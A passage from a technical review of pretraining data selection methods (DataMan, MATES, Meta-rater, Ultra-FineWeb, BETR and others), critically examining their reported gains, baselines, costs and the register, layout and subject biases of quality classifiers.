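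The exception was professional law, with a reported drop from 33.9 to 24.7 percent that would be serious on a test of 1,534 questions. However, the paper seems to have swapped the starting scores of professional law and international law. It gives international law a starting score of 25.5 percent, which is impossible on a test of 121 questions because 30 correct answers make 24.8 percent and 31 make 25.6. If the two starting scores are exchanged, international law rose from 33.9 to 35.5 percent, a gain of two questions, and professional law fell slightly, from 25.5 to 24.7 percent.

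The extra training also failed to improve perplexity. On held-out legal text, for example, perplexity rose from 7.92 to 8.06, which is surprising because the model had just been trained on more legal text. The experiment is weak evidence that the subject labels help to build specialist models.

### When perplexity and benchmark scores disagree

The Score 4 model had a better perplexity than the Score 5 model, 10.21 compared with 10.52, but a lower task average. The Score 5 model was better at predicting code, Wikipedia, scientific papers and books, but worse on C4's web pages, with a perplexity of 16.4 compared with 14.9. Most of the held-out text comes from the web, so the overall perplexity largely reflects how well each model predicts web pages. The FineWeb-Edu filter had a similar effect, improving benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary pages.

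Perplexity and task averages also conflict for the thirteen specific criteria. Selecting by nine of them gave worse perplexity than random sampling, but selecting by any of the thirteen gave a higher task average. Structural standardization had the worst perplexity of the group, at 12.11, and still averaged 47.4 on the tasks. The Score 1 model was worst on both measures, with a perplexity of 23.8, so perplexity can identify a very bad corpus, but it is a poor guide for choosing between two decent ones.

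Peng and colleagues found that perplexity was most weakly related to performance on LogiQA and MMLU. They suggest that these tasks involve specialized subjects or complex reasoning that perplexity doesn't capture. A simpler explanation is that the models were close to guessing on both tasks, so there was hardly any difference in ability for perplexity to predict.

In discussing its longer run, the DataMan paper says that DataMan modestly improves perplexity over selecting text by educational value. But the paper's results show worse perplexity for DataMan, at 9.93 compared with 9.81 for educational value (lower is better).

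### Were the rivals trained in the same way?

The rival methods' scores in the 30-billion-token experiment appear to come from the earlier QuRating paper. The task averages in all fifteen rows for random sampling, QuRating and other existing methods match, to a tenth of a point, those Wettig and colleagues published. Fifteen newly trained models would not reproduce the old results so exactly. Wettig and colleagues released their models, so Peng and colleagues probably reused the models or the published scores.

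Reusing published models saves a lot of computing, but it introduces other differences between the models being compared. The QuRating models were trained on text selected from a smaller pool. Peng and colleagues also merged the last three saved copies of each model, which smooths out fluctuations late in training and may raise scores a little. Wettig and colleagues don't mention doing this.

Only DataMan's selection rule also balanced subjects as well as sources. This may explain some of DataMan's lead over QuRating, because selecting for educational value shifts a corpus toward research and schooling. It can't explain the lead over random text, since a random sample already has the pool's mix of subjects.

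Several results suggest that the random baseline is too low for a fair comparison. One is that the gains were similar across the thirteen criteria. Twelve of the criteria produced average scores between 47.4 and 48.7, and the mean across all thirteen was 47.9, 3 points above random. A shared element of general quality could explain this, since most of the ratings are correlated, but creativity correlates only weakly with the others and selecting for it still gained 2.8 points.

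The gain from selecting for sensitivity is harder to explain. The resulting model beat the random baseline by 3.4 points, but GPT-4's average sensitivity rating in the labelled sample was about 4.8 out of 5. Ratings are whole numbers, so at most about a fifth of the sample can have been rated below 5. In a small test, DataMan gave a 5 for sensitivity even to a set of spam messages and a string of random characters. If the pool resembles the sample, selecting for sensitivity is close to drawing at random from most of it.

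About 84 percent of the pool has an Overall Score of 4 or 5, and the models trained on those two levels averaged 47.9 and 49.1. Weighting the results for all five levels by their shares of the pool gives a rough estimate of 47.7 for a model trained on a random sample. The reported baseline is 44.9, barely above the Score 3 model. A mixture needn't perform like the average of its parts, but a shortfall of nearly 3 points also suggests that the baseline model was trained differently.

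The longer run should be a fairer comparison, because Wettig and colleagues had published no models of that size to reuse, but its random baseline is also odd. Doubling the random sample should have lowered perplexity, which instead rose from 10.70 to 10.81. Perplexity rose only on C4, from 13.9 to 16.5, and fell on every other source. Something other than the number of tokens must have changed, so the 3.0-point lead isn't clean evidence either.

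The most trustworthy comparison is between Overall Scores 4 and 5. The same team trained both models on text from the same pool, and both levels have enough text that neither selection needed repeated documents. The difference was 1.2 points. Peng and colleagues tried several random seeds when they trained DataMan itself, but they give one result for each test model and no range. Wettig and colleagues changed the average by 0.5 or 0.6 points just by reordering the same training text. The difference between Scores 4 and 5 is probably real, but a second run of each model would make it much more convincing.

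The steady rise from Score 1 to Score 5 is better evidence that the ratings capture something useful. The largest step, from 1 to 2, is the least reliable because too little text was rated 1 to fill the token budget.

### An outside test against the DCLM classifier

In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2026) used DataMan's score as a reward for a model that rewrites web pages. They call DataMan the state of the art in quality assessment, so they had no obvious reason to make it look weak. In an appendix, they also tested how well DataMan's score selects existing pages.

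Yu and Xiong started with a 72-billion-token sample of Common Crawl pages that had been deduplicated and filtered with hand-written rules, but not with a quality classifier. For the main comparison, each method kept 7.2 billion tokens, or 10 percent of the pool. They then trained 1.4-billion-parameter models for 28.8 billion tokens, so each page appeared about four times. The table gives scores on 22 tasks, rescaled like DCLM's Core score but with a maximum of 1. The last column shows results for combining 7.2 billion tokens from each of the two scorers.

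| Task group | Random | DataMan | DCLM classifier | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 0.283 | 0.314 | 0.323 | 0.326 |
| Language understanding | 0.339 | 0.326 | 0.384 | 0.372 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.199 | 0.175 | 0.196 | 0.199 |
| Symbolic problem solving | 0.168 | 0.167 | 0.198 | 0.190 |
| World knowledge | 0.236 | 0.277 | 0.287 | 0.286 |
| All 22 tasks | 0.250 | 0.256 | 0.286 | 0.281 |

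DataMan's gain over random selection was less than a fifth of the DCLM classifier's. DataMan came close to the DCLM classifier on commonsense and world knowledge, but did worse than random selection in the other three task groups. Language understanding alone accounted for more than half of the gap between the two scorers.

The small overall gain may still be real. Yu and Xiong repeated one of their DCLM-filtered runs with three random samples of the pool, and the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.00025. But that run used 400-million-parameter models, and they didn't repeat the comparison of selectors. If the larger models' scores vary as little, a gain of 0.006 is well beyond noise, though too small to justify much expensive scoring.

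The contrast with the original results remains when both are put on the same scale. After rescaling, models in Peng and colleagues' 30-billion-token experiment score 0.217 across the ten tasks when trained on random text and 0.278 when trained on text with an Overall Score of 5. In the longer run, the scores are 0.258 and 0.300. DataMan's published gains on this scale are 0.061 and 0.043, roughly seven to nine times what Yu and Xiong measured.

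### Why the results differ

The choice of tasks can't fully explain the difference, because seven of Peng and colleagues' ten tasks are also among the 22. HellaSwag, where DataMan gained most in the longer run, counts twice in the language-understanding group, yet DataMan scored below random selection in that group. Other tasks there may have lowered its score.

DataMan could look like the best method in one paper and a weak one in the other because the papers compared it with different methods. Peng and colleagues never compared it with the DCLM classifier, so their results don't contradict the classifier's lead. *Predictive Data Selection* also found the DCLM classifier to be the strongest earlier method when keeping 10 percent of a similar web pool. The classifier did have an advantage in Yu and Xiong's test, since Li and colleagues had developed it on text from the same collection and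 chosen its settings using mostly the same tasks. But that advantage doesn't explain why DataMan barely beat random selection.

The pool probably matters more. Peng and colleagues selected from several sources in fixed proportions. Yu and Xiong's pool contained only web pages, so DataMan had to distinguish good pages from bad ones within a single source. Its ratings also favor some subjects. In the labelled sample, GPT-4's average Overall Score was 4.71 for mathematics but 3.82 for entertainment and 3.70 for online retail. Selecting by this score without balancing subjects removes a lot of everyday writing. That could explain the poor results on language understanding, because many of those tasks involve ordinary scenes and stories. Repeating the test with balanced subjects would show whether this is the cause.

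DataMan's five-level scale may also put it at a disadvantage. If more than a tenth of Yu and Xiong's pages received a 5, as happened in Peng and colleagues' pool, Yu and Xiong would have needed another rule to choose among the tied pages. The DCLM classifier can rank every page, and its advantage depends heavily on strict selection. The outside test may therefore have compared a strict filter with a loose one.

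The remaining explanation is the doubtful random baseline, which requires no special assumption about web pages. Yu and Xiong trained their random-selection model themselves, in the same setting as their other models. If Peng and colleagues had done this in their main experiment, their 4.2-point gain would probably have been smaller, though by how much is uncertain because the pools are so different.

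The evidence favors the DCLM classifier for selecting a small, strict set of web pages, and it also takes far less compute to run. DataMan may be more useful for finding additional text. Adding its 7.2 billion tokens to the DCLM selection gave a score of 0.281, slightly below the DCLM selection alone, while doubling the text by going further down the DCLM ranking gave 0.271. DataMan therefore seems to find some useful pages that the DCLM classifier ranks too low, which would help a model builder who needs more distinct text than the classifier's top tenth provides.

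## Scorers trained on measured effects on models

A teacher's rating of a page is only an indirect guide to what a model will learn from it. Researchers can measure a text's effect directly by training a model on it and checking how the model's loss or benchmark scores change. Doing this for every page would take far more compute than the training run it was meant to improve, so researchers measure a sample and train a small scorer on the results, as they do with model ratings. Data-conditioning is also a measured effect, and Nait Saada and colleagues report that small models can estimate it reliably, but it compares whole datasets and doesn't score single pages.

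These scorers need a test instead of a written definition of quality. The choice of test matters as much as the definition would, because a page scores well if it helps a model do well on that test.

### One training step on one document

Yu, Das and Xiong (2024), in *MATES*, score a document by its influence, the fall in a model's loss on a reference task after one training step on that document:

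influence(x) = L(M) − L(M′)

Here L is the loss on the reference task, M is the model in its current state, and M′ is the same model after one step on document x. A positive value means the step helped. The reference task was LAMBADA, in which a model supplies the missing last word of a passage.

With a 1-billion-parameter model, each measurement took about 2.5 seconds on one GPU. The 160,000 measurements Yu and colleagues made over the training run took about 110 GPU hours. They trained BERT-base, a small language model, to predict influence from a document's text. They then scored the pool with this predictor and drew 20 percent of the documents, using the same kind of temperature sampling as QuRating. After every 10,000 training steps, they measured influence again on the current model, updated the predictor and made a new selection.

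The measurements were repeated because a document's influence changes during training. One Wikipedia passage about American football ranked second among 80,000 documents after 20,000 steps and about 23,000th after 30,000. Some of that fall is probably noise, since the top of any long list of noisy measurements includes lucky results that won't repeat. But a predictor trained only on early measurements also selected worse text. Its correlation with later measurements stayed below 0.5, while the updated predictor reached about 0.7, which still leaves roughly half of the variation in ranks unexplained.

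Individual scores can also be hard to believe. After 40,000 steps, the second-ranked document was a page on forklift training that reads like machine-written filler ("And forklift is only getting more popular"). Yu and colleagues present it as an example of rare knowledge. A rating model would probably reject it, but one measurement isn't enough to show which scorer is right.

MATES trained models on 25 billion tokens and tested them on nine tasks, which didn't include LAMBADA. The 1-billion-parameter model averaged 47.5 with MATES, 46.9 with QuRating's educational value and 46.4 with randomly selected text. The 410-million-parameter model scored 45.8, 45.2 and 44.5, in the same order. The paper prints a standard error of about 1.4 beside each average, but that is roughly the mean of the nine task errors. If the tasks are independent, the error of the average is nearer 0.5. The gain over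 random selection is therefore probably real. The 0.6-point lead over QuRating could be chance, although it appeared at both model sizes.

Selection took 11.5 percent of the total computation for the larger model. QuRating's scoring took more computation than the training. But a builder can reuse QuRating's scores for any number of models, while influence scores apply to only one model at one stage of its training.

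Changing the reference task changes which benchmarks improve. In a short test, Yu and colleagues replaced LAMBADA with FLAN, a varied collection of instructions. Accuracy rose from 42.2 to 45.1 percent on ARC-Easy's science questions but fell from 59.1 to 56.2 percent on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. The overall average hardly changed.

One outside test, in *Meta-rater* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), found no benefit. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on text chosen by predicted influence scored 43.79, compared with 43.78 for one trained on random text. The test kept only the highest-scoring documents instead of sampling, and the paper doesn't describe updating the predictor during training. The selection rule, or the predictor if it wasn't updated, could have removed the gain, so the result doesn't refute the original method, but it suggests that the method depends on details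 that are easy to leave out.

### Documents that overlap or help each other

MATES assumes that documents' influences add up, so two copies of a useful document would both score highly, even though a model learns little from the second. *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found that picking the best individual documents and picking the best group led to different selections after only about a hundred choices, less than one training batch.

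The paper's method, Group-MATES, measures the effect of training on two documents in succession. From 80,000 such pairs, a small model learns to predict their joint influence. At its starting settings, the formula is:

influence(a, b) = s_a + (1 − sim) × s_b

Here s_a and s_b are the predicted influences of the single documents, and sim is their similarity, from −1 to 1. The second document adds nothing if it is identical to the first (sim = 1), its full value if the two are unrelated (sim = 0), and double its value if they are opposites (sim = −1). Training then adjusts how strongly similarity counts. In one measured pair, a worked solution became more valuable when paired with a definition of the greatest common divisor, which the solution uses.

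The next table gives scores on DCLM's 22 core tasks, where a perfect score is 1. All the text had already passed the DCLM classifier, so the gains are in addition to any from that filter.

| Selection | 412 million parameters | 1.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.214 | 0.295 |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 0.218 | 0.293 |
| MATES | 0.223 | 0.303 |
| Group-MATES | 0.235 | 0.307 |

Measured influence revealed useful differences that the DCLM classifier had missed. The FineWeb-Edu classifier helped little as a second filter. On the larger model, it improved world knowledge but cut the reading comprehension score from 0.221 to 0.147. Group-MATES accounted for 6.7 percent of the total computation in the larger run. Its relative gain over randomly selected text fell from 10.1 percent on the smaller model to 4.2 percent on the larger one, which is a poor sign for much larger models,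 though two sizes can't establish a trend. The reference task was 128 examples from FLAN, which rewrites public benchmarks as instructions, so the selection may have indirectly targeted some of the 22 tasks.

Research on influence has continued in 2026, and some of it uses influence as a reward for models that write training text. *OPUS* (2026) selects data at every training iteration, and *DAiSy* (2026) also estimates usefulness while the model trains. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) addresses the dependence on a chosen reference task. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), which concerns code models, notes that a small predictor's limited capacity caps its accuracy and that relying too heavily on influence can make the training data less varied.

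### Learning how much each rating should count

Meta-rater keeps the opinion-based ratings and uses measured effects only to decide how to combine them. Zhuang and colleagues gave every document 25 scores. Eleven came from rating models and other classifiers, including QuRating's four criteria and the FineWeb-Edu classifier. The rest were simple text statistics and DSIR-style measures of similarity to books, Wikipedia and mathematics. A document's combined score is a weighted sum:

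Q(x) = w₁Q₁(x) + w₂Q₂(x) + … + w₂₅Q₂₅(x)

To find the weights, the researchers drew 256 random sets. For each set, they selected the top-scoring text, trained a tiny model with 18 million parameters on it, and measured its validation loss. They then fitted a regression that predicts the loss from the weights, which let them search many more combinations without thousands of further training runs. Finally, they averaged the combinations with the lowest predicted loss.

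The final 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on 30 billion tokens from SlimPajama and averaged 47.0 on eight tasks. Randomly chosen text gave 43.8, the FineWeb-Edu classifier 45.8, and QuRating's educational value, the best single rating, 46.2. Giving all 25 scores equal weight instead of learning the weights produced only 44.7. Most of the gain came from knowledge questions. On commonsense tasks, educational value alone did better than the learned combination, 46.7 to 45.4.

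That advantage over the best single rating depends on having enough tiny models. With 128 instead of 256, the results by task group average about 45.9, slightly below educational value alone. Using 512 raised the average to about 47.3. The size of the tiny models mattered less in the one check Zhuang and colleagues made, where models with 46 million parameters led to a selection that overlapped 94.6 percent with the original. But 46 million is less than a hundredth of the size of their largest final model, so the check doesn't show whether the same text would work best for a large model.

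Educational value has the highest learned weight, at 5.6 percent, where an equal share would be 4 percent. Writing style has almost none, at 0.05 percent, which Zhuang and colleagues connect with QuRating's finding that selecting for writing style barely helped. In their own experiment, though, selecting for writing style alone beat random text by 2 points. Its weight is probably low because the other 24 scores already cover most of what it contributes, so the weights may not rank the criteria by how useful each is alone.

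They also trained larger models, but compared them only with models trained on randomly selected text. The reported gains are 1.7 points at 3.3 billion parameters and 3.1 points at 7.2 billion. The second figure seems to contain an arithmetic error. The task-group scores for the larger random baseline average 52.9, not the printed 52.1, which reduces the gain to 2.4 points. That baseline may also be unusually weak, since it scores no better than the 3.3-billion-parameter baseline despite being larger and trained on 50 percent more text.

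The tiny models took less than 1 percent as much computation as the 1.3-billion-parameter run. Producing the ratings took 1.4 times as much as that run, and more than three quarters of the rating computation went to four new criteria. The ratings took 17 percent as much computation as the 3.3-billion-parameter run. Meta-rater therefore makes most sense for a builder who already has the ratings or plans to train several models.

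### Testing a classifier's positive examples

Builders of reference-set classifiers normally find out whether they chose good trusted examples only after filtering a corpus and training a model on it. *Ultra-FineWeb* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests the examples first. It takes a 1.2-billion-parameter model already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens and continues training it for about 10 billion more, of which 30 percent are candidate examples and the rest the usual mixture. It then compares this model with one that continued on the usual mixture alone. Candidates that raise benchmark scores become positive examples for a fastText classifier, and the same short test is used to check the text that the classifier selects.

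Each test takes about 110 GPU hours, compared with 1,200 for training a model of that size from scratch on 100 billion tokens. The 110 hours exclude training the starting model on 1.1 trillion tokens, which would have taken about 13,000 GPU hours at the same rate. A team without such a model would need to run roughly a dozen tests to save as many GPU hours as it spent training one.

To check the short test, Wang and colleagues compared FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu using both that test and full runs. The two methods agreed on which corpus was better for each of eight tasks. But the average difference was only 0.3 points in the short test, against 2.9 in the full runs when recalculated from the individual scores. A test that produces such small differences may separate a good source from a bad one but miss the difference between two good ones. The two averages are less comparable because different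 software scored each kind of run, and one pair of corpora is a small sample.

The accepted examples came from familiar sources: pages that a large model had rated highly, OpenHermes and ELI5, textbooks, machine-written lessons and selected web pages. Models trained for 100 billion tokens on text chosen by the resulting classifier averaged 45.9 on nine English tasks, compared with 44.6 for FineWeb-Edu and 42.3 for unfiltered FineWeb. More than a third of the lead over FineWeb-Edu came from one task, CommonsenseQA. The comparison changed the positive examples, the negative examples and the type of classifier at once. A fastText classifier trained on untested candidates would have shown how much the testing contributed.

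Repeating the process soon stopped helping. A second round of training the classifier on its own selections raised the average from 44.8 to 45.9, and a third lowered it slightly. Keeping only pages that several classifiers accepted raised the average to 46.3, but narrowed the range of tasks the model was good at. Compared with unfiltered text, ARC-Easy rose by 14 points, while HellaSwag, PIQA (a test of everyday physical reasoning) and WinoGrande (a test of working out what a pronoun refers to) each fell by roughly 1 to 2 points.

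*MiniCPM4* used this filter for an 8-billion-parameter model that matched Alibaba's Qwen3-8B after training on 8 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen3-8B. The team also generated new text for mathematics and code and changed the training method, so the reduction in tokens can't be attributed to the filter alone.

### Ranking pages by closeness to benchmark questions

In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi and colleagues (2025) use benchmarks directly as the target for data selection, without measuring each document's effect on a model. They argue that developers already tune their filters to raise benchmark scores, so benchmarks already influence which data is selected.

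Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), turns about 14,000 benchmark questions and a sample of 10 million web pages into embeddings. Each question ranks all the pages by similarity, and a page's score depends on the best rank it gets from any question:

S(x) = maxᵢ v(rᵢ(x))

Here rᵢ(x) is the rank of page x for question i, and v is a function that assigns higher values to better ranks. A page reaches the top tenth only if it is among the about 200 pages closest to at least one question. A fastText classifier then learns to recognize that top tenth and scores the whole pool.

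Scoring pages by their closest match to any benchmark question gave a mean accuracy of 62.2 percent, compared with 58.2 percent when scoring by average closeness to all the questions. Training a classifier to tell benchmark questions from web pages gave 59.7 percent, although it could separate the two almost perfectly. It probably learned to recognize the format of exam questions. Builders who simply add benchmark questions to a classifier's reference set risk the same problem.

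With ten standard benchmarks as the target, models trained on data selected by BETR reached the same accuracy as models trained on the DCLM classifier's selections, using 55 percent of the training computation on one pool and 40 percent on another. BETR's target questions came from the benchmarks' training sets. Using test questions instead made almost no difference, so leaked answers don't seem to explain the gain.

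### What happens on other tasks

Mizrahi and colleagues also tested their models on 39 other benchmarks and made a second data selection that targeted those 39. The table shows average scores for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Selection | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM classifier | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR, aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
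| BETR, aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Targeting the ten benchmarks gained 1.7 points over the DCLM classifier on those ten but lost 2.1 on the others. Targeting the 39 roughly tied with the DCLM classifier on both sets, even though that selection used all the available questions from the 39 and held none back for testing. The same approach did better on Nemotron-CC, a different pool, where it scored 66.6 on the ten benchmarks it hadn't targeted, compared with 65.9 for the DCLM classifier and 65.7 for NVIDIA's own high-quality tier. This modest gain is the paper's best evidence that the approach helps on untargeted tasks.

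Narrower targets hurt performance more. In shorter runs, Mizrahi and colleagues filtered text to match one benchmark at a time, and five of the ten models had a lower overall average than a model trained on unfiltered text. LAMBADA was the worst target, with an average of 52.1 against 56.0 for no filter. Yet MATES used LAMBADA as its reference task and improved the average score on nine other tasks. The experiments differ in many ways, but one plausible reason is that text can help a model predict missing words without resembling a LAMBADA passage. A similarity score misses that benefit, which can be detected by measuring how a training step on the text changes the model's performance.

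The methods also don't pick out a single set of good pages. The DCLM classifier and BETR aimed at the 39 shared only 32 percent of their chosen documents, yet the models trained on them scored nearly the same. BETR's two selections shared 47 percent, and the models trained on those had different strengths.

### Larger models need looser filters

Mizrahi and colleagues trained models on the top 3, 10 and 30 percent of Nemotron-CC, and on all of it, with different amounts of computation. Strict selection worked best for small training runs, and looser selection overtook it as the runs grew. They fitted this formula for the best percentage of tokens to keep:

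F(C) = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Sixteen times as much computation doubles the share worth keeping.

| Training operations | Best share to keep, by the formula |
|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 4% |
| 10²¹ | 7% |
| 10²² | 13% |
| 10²³ | 22% |

The paper's summary gives 3 percent at 10²⁰ operations and 30 percent at 10²³, the nearest rates the researchers tested. The models behind their scaling curves used at most 6 × 10²¹ operations, so the last two rows are projections. Taken literally, the formula implies no filtering beyond about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, but Mizrahi and colleagues warn that another curve may fit better as the share approaches 100 percent.

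No model in these runs repeated any text, so a shortage of data can't explain the result. The suggested explanation is that larger models can learn from noisier text and gain more from its variety. If so, filters chosen in experiments on small models, as most of those described so far were, will tend to be too strict for large ones.

The formula applies when builders balance model size and training length to get the most from their computation. Many instead train a small model for much longer because it is cheaper to run. When Mizrahi and colleagues kept the model size fixed and added training text, the best share rose much more slowly.

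## What the scorers reward: register, layout and subject

Two pages with the same facts can get different quality scores because they differ in register or layout. Register is the style of a text, which may be encyclopedic, academic, chatty or literary. Layout includes headings, lists and the order of the parts. Scores also depend on subject, so a chemistry lesson may outrank a holiday blog even if each is good of its kind. To separate these influences from quality, researchers have to change one while keeping the others fixed, which is difficult.

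### Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tried to change the presentation of web pages without changing their content. They had Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia. They told it to keep every fact, add nothing, preserve exact names and dates, and stay within 10 percent of the original length. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two NVIDIA scorers built on the same embedding model.

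| Scorer | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Share newly reaching 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NVIDIA, Mixtral version | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron version | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column covers pages whose originals scored 2 or lower. The paper's abstract gives about 7 percent for the FineWeb-Edu classifier, but its results section gives 6 percent for that classifier and about 7 percent for the Mixtral version. The 6 percent figure is safer to use.

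Six percent is a lot because the FineWeb-Edu threshold normally keeps only about 9 percent of the text, so rewriting every page this way could increase the amount kept by more than half. The classifier had the smallest average rise of the three but was the worst at the top of the scale, where about 1 percent of the rewritten pages passed a threshold of 4.

Some individual pages' scores changed much more than the averages. A customer's review of a tea with chocolate chips rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3 and would pass FineWeb-Edu's filter. A blogger's invitation to reply to a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79. The model kept the haiku but replaced the chatty text around it with third-person sentences under headings. A classroom exercise on binary code, already written as teaching material, went from 4.17 to 4.15.

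### Did the rewriting also improve the pages?

Some of the rise may be deserved. A model that rewrites a messy page is likely to drop leftover menu text, repair broken sentences and put the main point first. The FineWeb-Edu prompt explicitly rewards coherent, organized writing, so a tidier page should score higher under its definition. The embedding model takes at most 512 tokens, so moving the substance of a long page toward the top could also raise the score.

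Tidying can't explain the tea review's score, though. The third point on the FineWeb-Edu scale is for pages that introduce ideas from school curricula, and an account of one person's tea doesn't do that, however well organized it is. The scorer seems to have counted the review's encyclopedic tone as educational content.

The model didn't always follow its instructions, either. It added a sentence to the end of the binary-code page recommending the exercise to teachers. That page's score didn't rise, but similar additions to other pages could have raised their scores by changing the content.

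The experiment shows that presentation can move a page across the threshold, but not which part matters, because register and layout changed together and a model wrote every new version. One control would have the same model tidy each page but keep the original voice. Another would add only headings. Comparing these with the Wikipedia versions would separate the effects of cleaning, layout and register.

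It is also unclear whether the bias comes from the teacher or from the small model's errors in copying it. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz attribute much of the problem to the teacher because its ratings averaged 0.77 points above those of their human raters. But they chose the pages for that comparison partly to cover the teacher's scale evenly. Most web pages score low, so an even spread includes far more high-scoring pages than a random sample would, and high scores are more likely to be overestimates. The human ratings would probably have averaged lower even if the teacher's errors were random. A teacher that rates pages too high also isn't necessarily biased toward Wikipedia style. Testing for that bias would require having the teacher rate both versions of the same pages.

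The bias is easy to exploit, whatever its source. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that people who want to plant material in training corpora could reformat it to pass the filter. Nobody reads most of the pages in a pretraining corpus, so a scorer is often the last check on their content.

### DataMan and formal prose

Nobody has run the same rewriting test on DataMan, but its documentation suggests a similar pattern. Peng and colleagues checked their prompt against good and bad examples. The good examples included academic writing or formal reports for ten of the thirteen specific criteria, and the bad examples included blogs, social media, forum posts or online comments for eight. Creativity was the clearest exception, with poetry as a good example and technical documents as a bad one. Tuning the prompt on these documents may have strengthened a preference for formal genres instead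 of revealing it.

Some of these choices conflict with those of other builders. Forum questions and answers were used as an example of low semantic density, yet they make up half of the DCLM classifier's positive examples. Common tutorials were used as an example of low knowledge novelty, although how-to pages are valuable for at least one standard benchmark.

GPT-4's average ratings in the labelled sample also differ widely by subject. The table gives five of the fifteen domains.

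| Domain | Overall Score | Accuracy | Professionalism | Structural standardization | Knowledge novelty | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.71 | 4.66 | 4.86 | 4.59 | 3.94 | 2.80 |
| Law | 4.40 | 4.68 | 4.59 | 4.38 | 2.79 | 1.94 |
| Culture | 4.20 | 4.49 | 3.69 | 3.74 | 3.13 | 3.64 |
| Entertainment | 3.82 | 4.16 | 3.22 | 3.37 | 2.68 | 3.56 |
| Retail e-commerce | 3.70 | 4.20 | 3.46 | 3.41 | 2.38 | 2.86 |

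Online shops publish a lot of poor text, so some of the gap in Overall Score is probably fair. But mathematics leads entertainment by only half a point on accuracy, which mostly measures correct language. Its lead is 1.6 points on professionalism, which rewards technical terms, and 1.2 points on structural standardization. A film review rarely needs technical terms or a standard format, so it can be well written and still lose points on both.

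DataMan gave only one of the ten QuRating texts, a passage about the history of genome editing, an Overall Score of 5. The Fitzgerald novel and the restaurant review both got a 4, although DataMan gave the novel higher marks for accuracy, creativity and grammatical diversity. A builder who keeps only documents rated 5 would discard both. Wettig and colleagues had ranked the novel first for writing style, the genome passage second and the restaurant review sixth.

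The novel scored two points lower than the genome passage on both knowledge novelty and professionalism, the largest gaps between them. A featured Wikipedia article about a coal shortage also missed the top score. Its ratings matched the genome passage's except on novelty, professionalism and grammatical diversity, where it scored one point lower.

A text's subject may also affect ratings meant to measure other qualities. DataMan gave a Reddit post about a father's trouble with his employer's HR department a 4 for professionalism, but gave the novel and a film review a 3 each. The post is informal, but it mentions software engineering and patents, and DataMan labelled its domain as technology. One post is weak evidence, but it suggests that workplace vocabulary can raise the professionalism rating.

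### Which subjects and formats the classifiers keep

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also sorted FineWeb pages into 26 domains with an NVIDIA classifier and scored 20,000 pages from each. Science was among the highest-scoring domains, as expected from an educational filter. The Wikipedia-style versions had higher average scores than the originals in all 26 domains. In books and literature, roughly three quarters of the rewritten pages scored above or close to the median of the originals.

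Scorers can also overrate text that is about education but doesn't teach anything. Wettig and colleagues found such pages, about schools and universities, with high QuRating scores for educational value. They suggest that a better prompt or a stronger teacher model than GPT-3.5 might correct this.

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what filters keep. It sorts a 200-billion-token pool of web text into 24 topics and, separately, 24 formats, such as tutorial, news article or comment section. Llama 3.1 405B labelled a sample, and small classifiers were trained on its labels. On pages where the large model's confidence was at least 75 percent, the classifiers matched its topic label 93.5 percent of the time and its format label 91.8 percent of the time.

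They then measured how the mix changed when the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers each picked the top 30 billion tokens. They also estimated which mixes would work best for two benchmarks, the MMLU exam and HellaSwag's test of common sense. To do this, they trained 512 tiny models on random mixes and fitted a formula that predicts each benchmark's loss from the mix.

Each number in the table is a category's share of the selected text divided by its share of the pool, so 2.0 means twice as common and 0.5 half as common.

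| Category | FineWeb-Edu classifier | DCLM classifier | Best mix for MMLU | Best mix for HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Topics* | | | | |
| Science and technology | 3.8 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 0.5 |
| Health | 2.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Entertainment | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Games | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Home and hobbies | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| *Formats* | | | | |
| Knowledge article | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
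| Academic writing | 3.6 | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Tutorial | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| Question-and-answer forum | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Comment section | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Creative writing | 0.7 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| News article | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Of all formats, the FineWeb-Edu classifier most favors the knowledge article, defined as neutral, objective writing from Wikipedia or another reputable source. This result is consistent with the rewriting experiment, but it comes from ordinary, unaltered pages.

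The DCLM classifier favors a different register, raising the share of forum answers, comment sections and stories. It doesn't remove entertainment or games. Its preference for forum answers is unsurprising because its builders used a Reddit forum as a reference. It also cuts news articles to 0.4 times their original share, consistent with the very low scores for well-formed news described earlier. Each scorer leans toward the kinds of text that its prompt describes or its reference set contains, so it is too broad to say that quality scorers prefer Wikipedia style.

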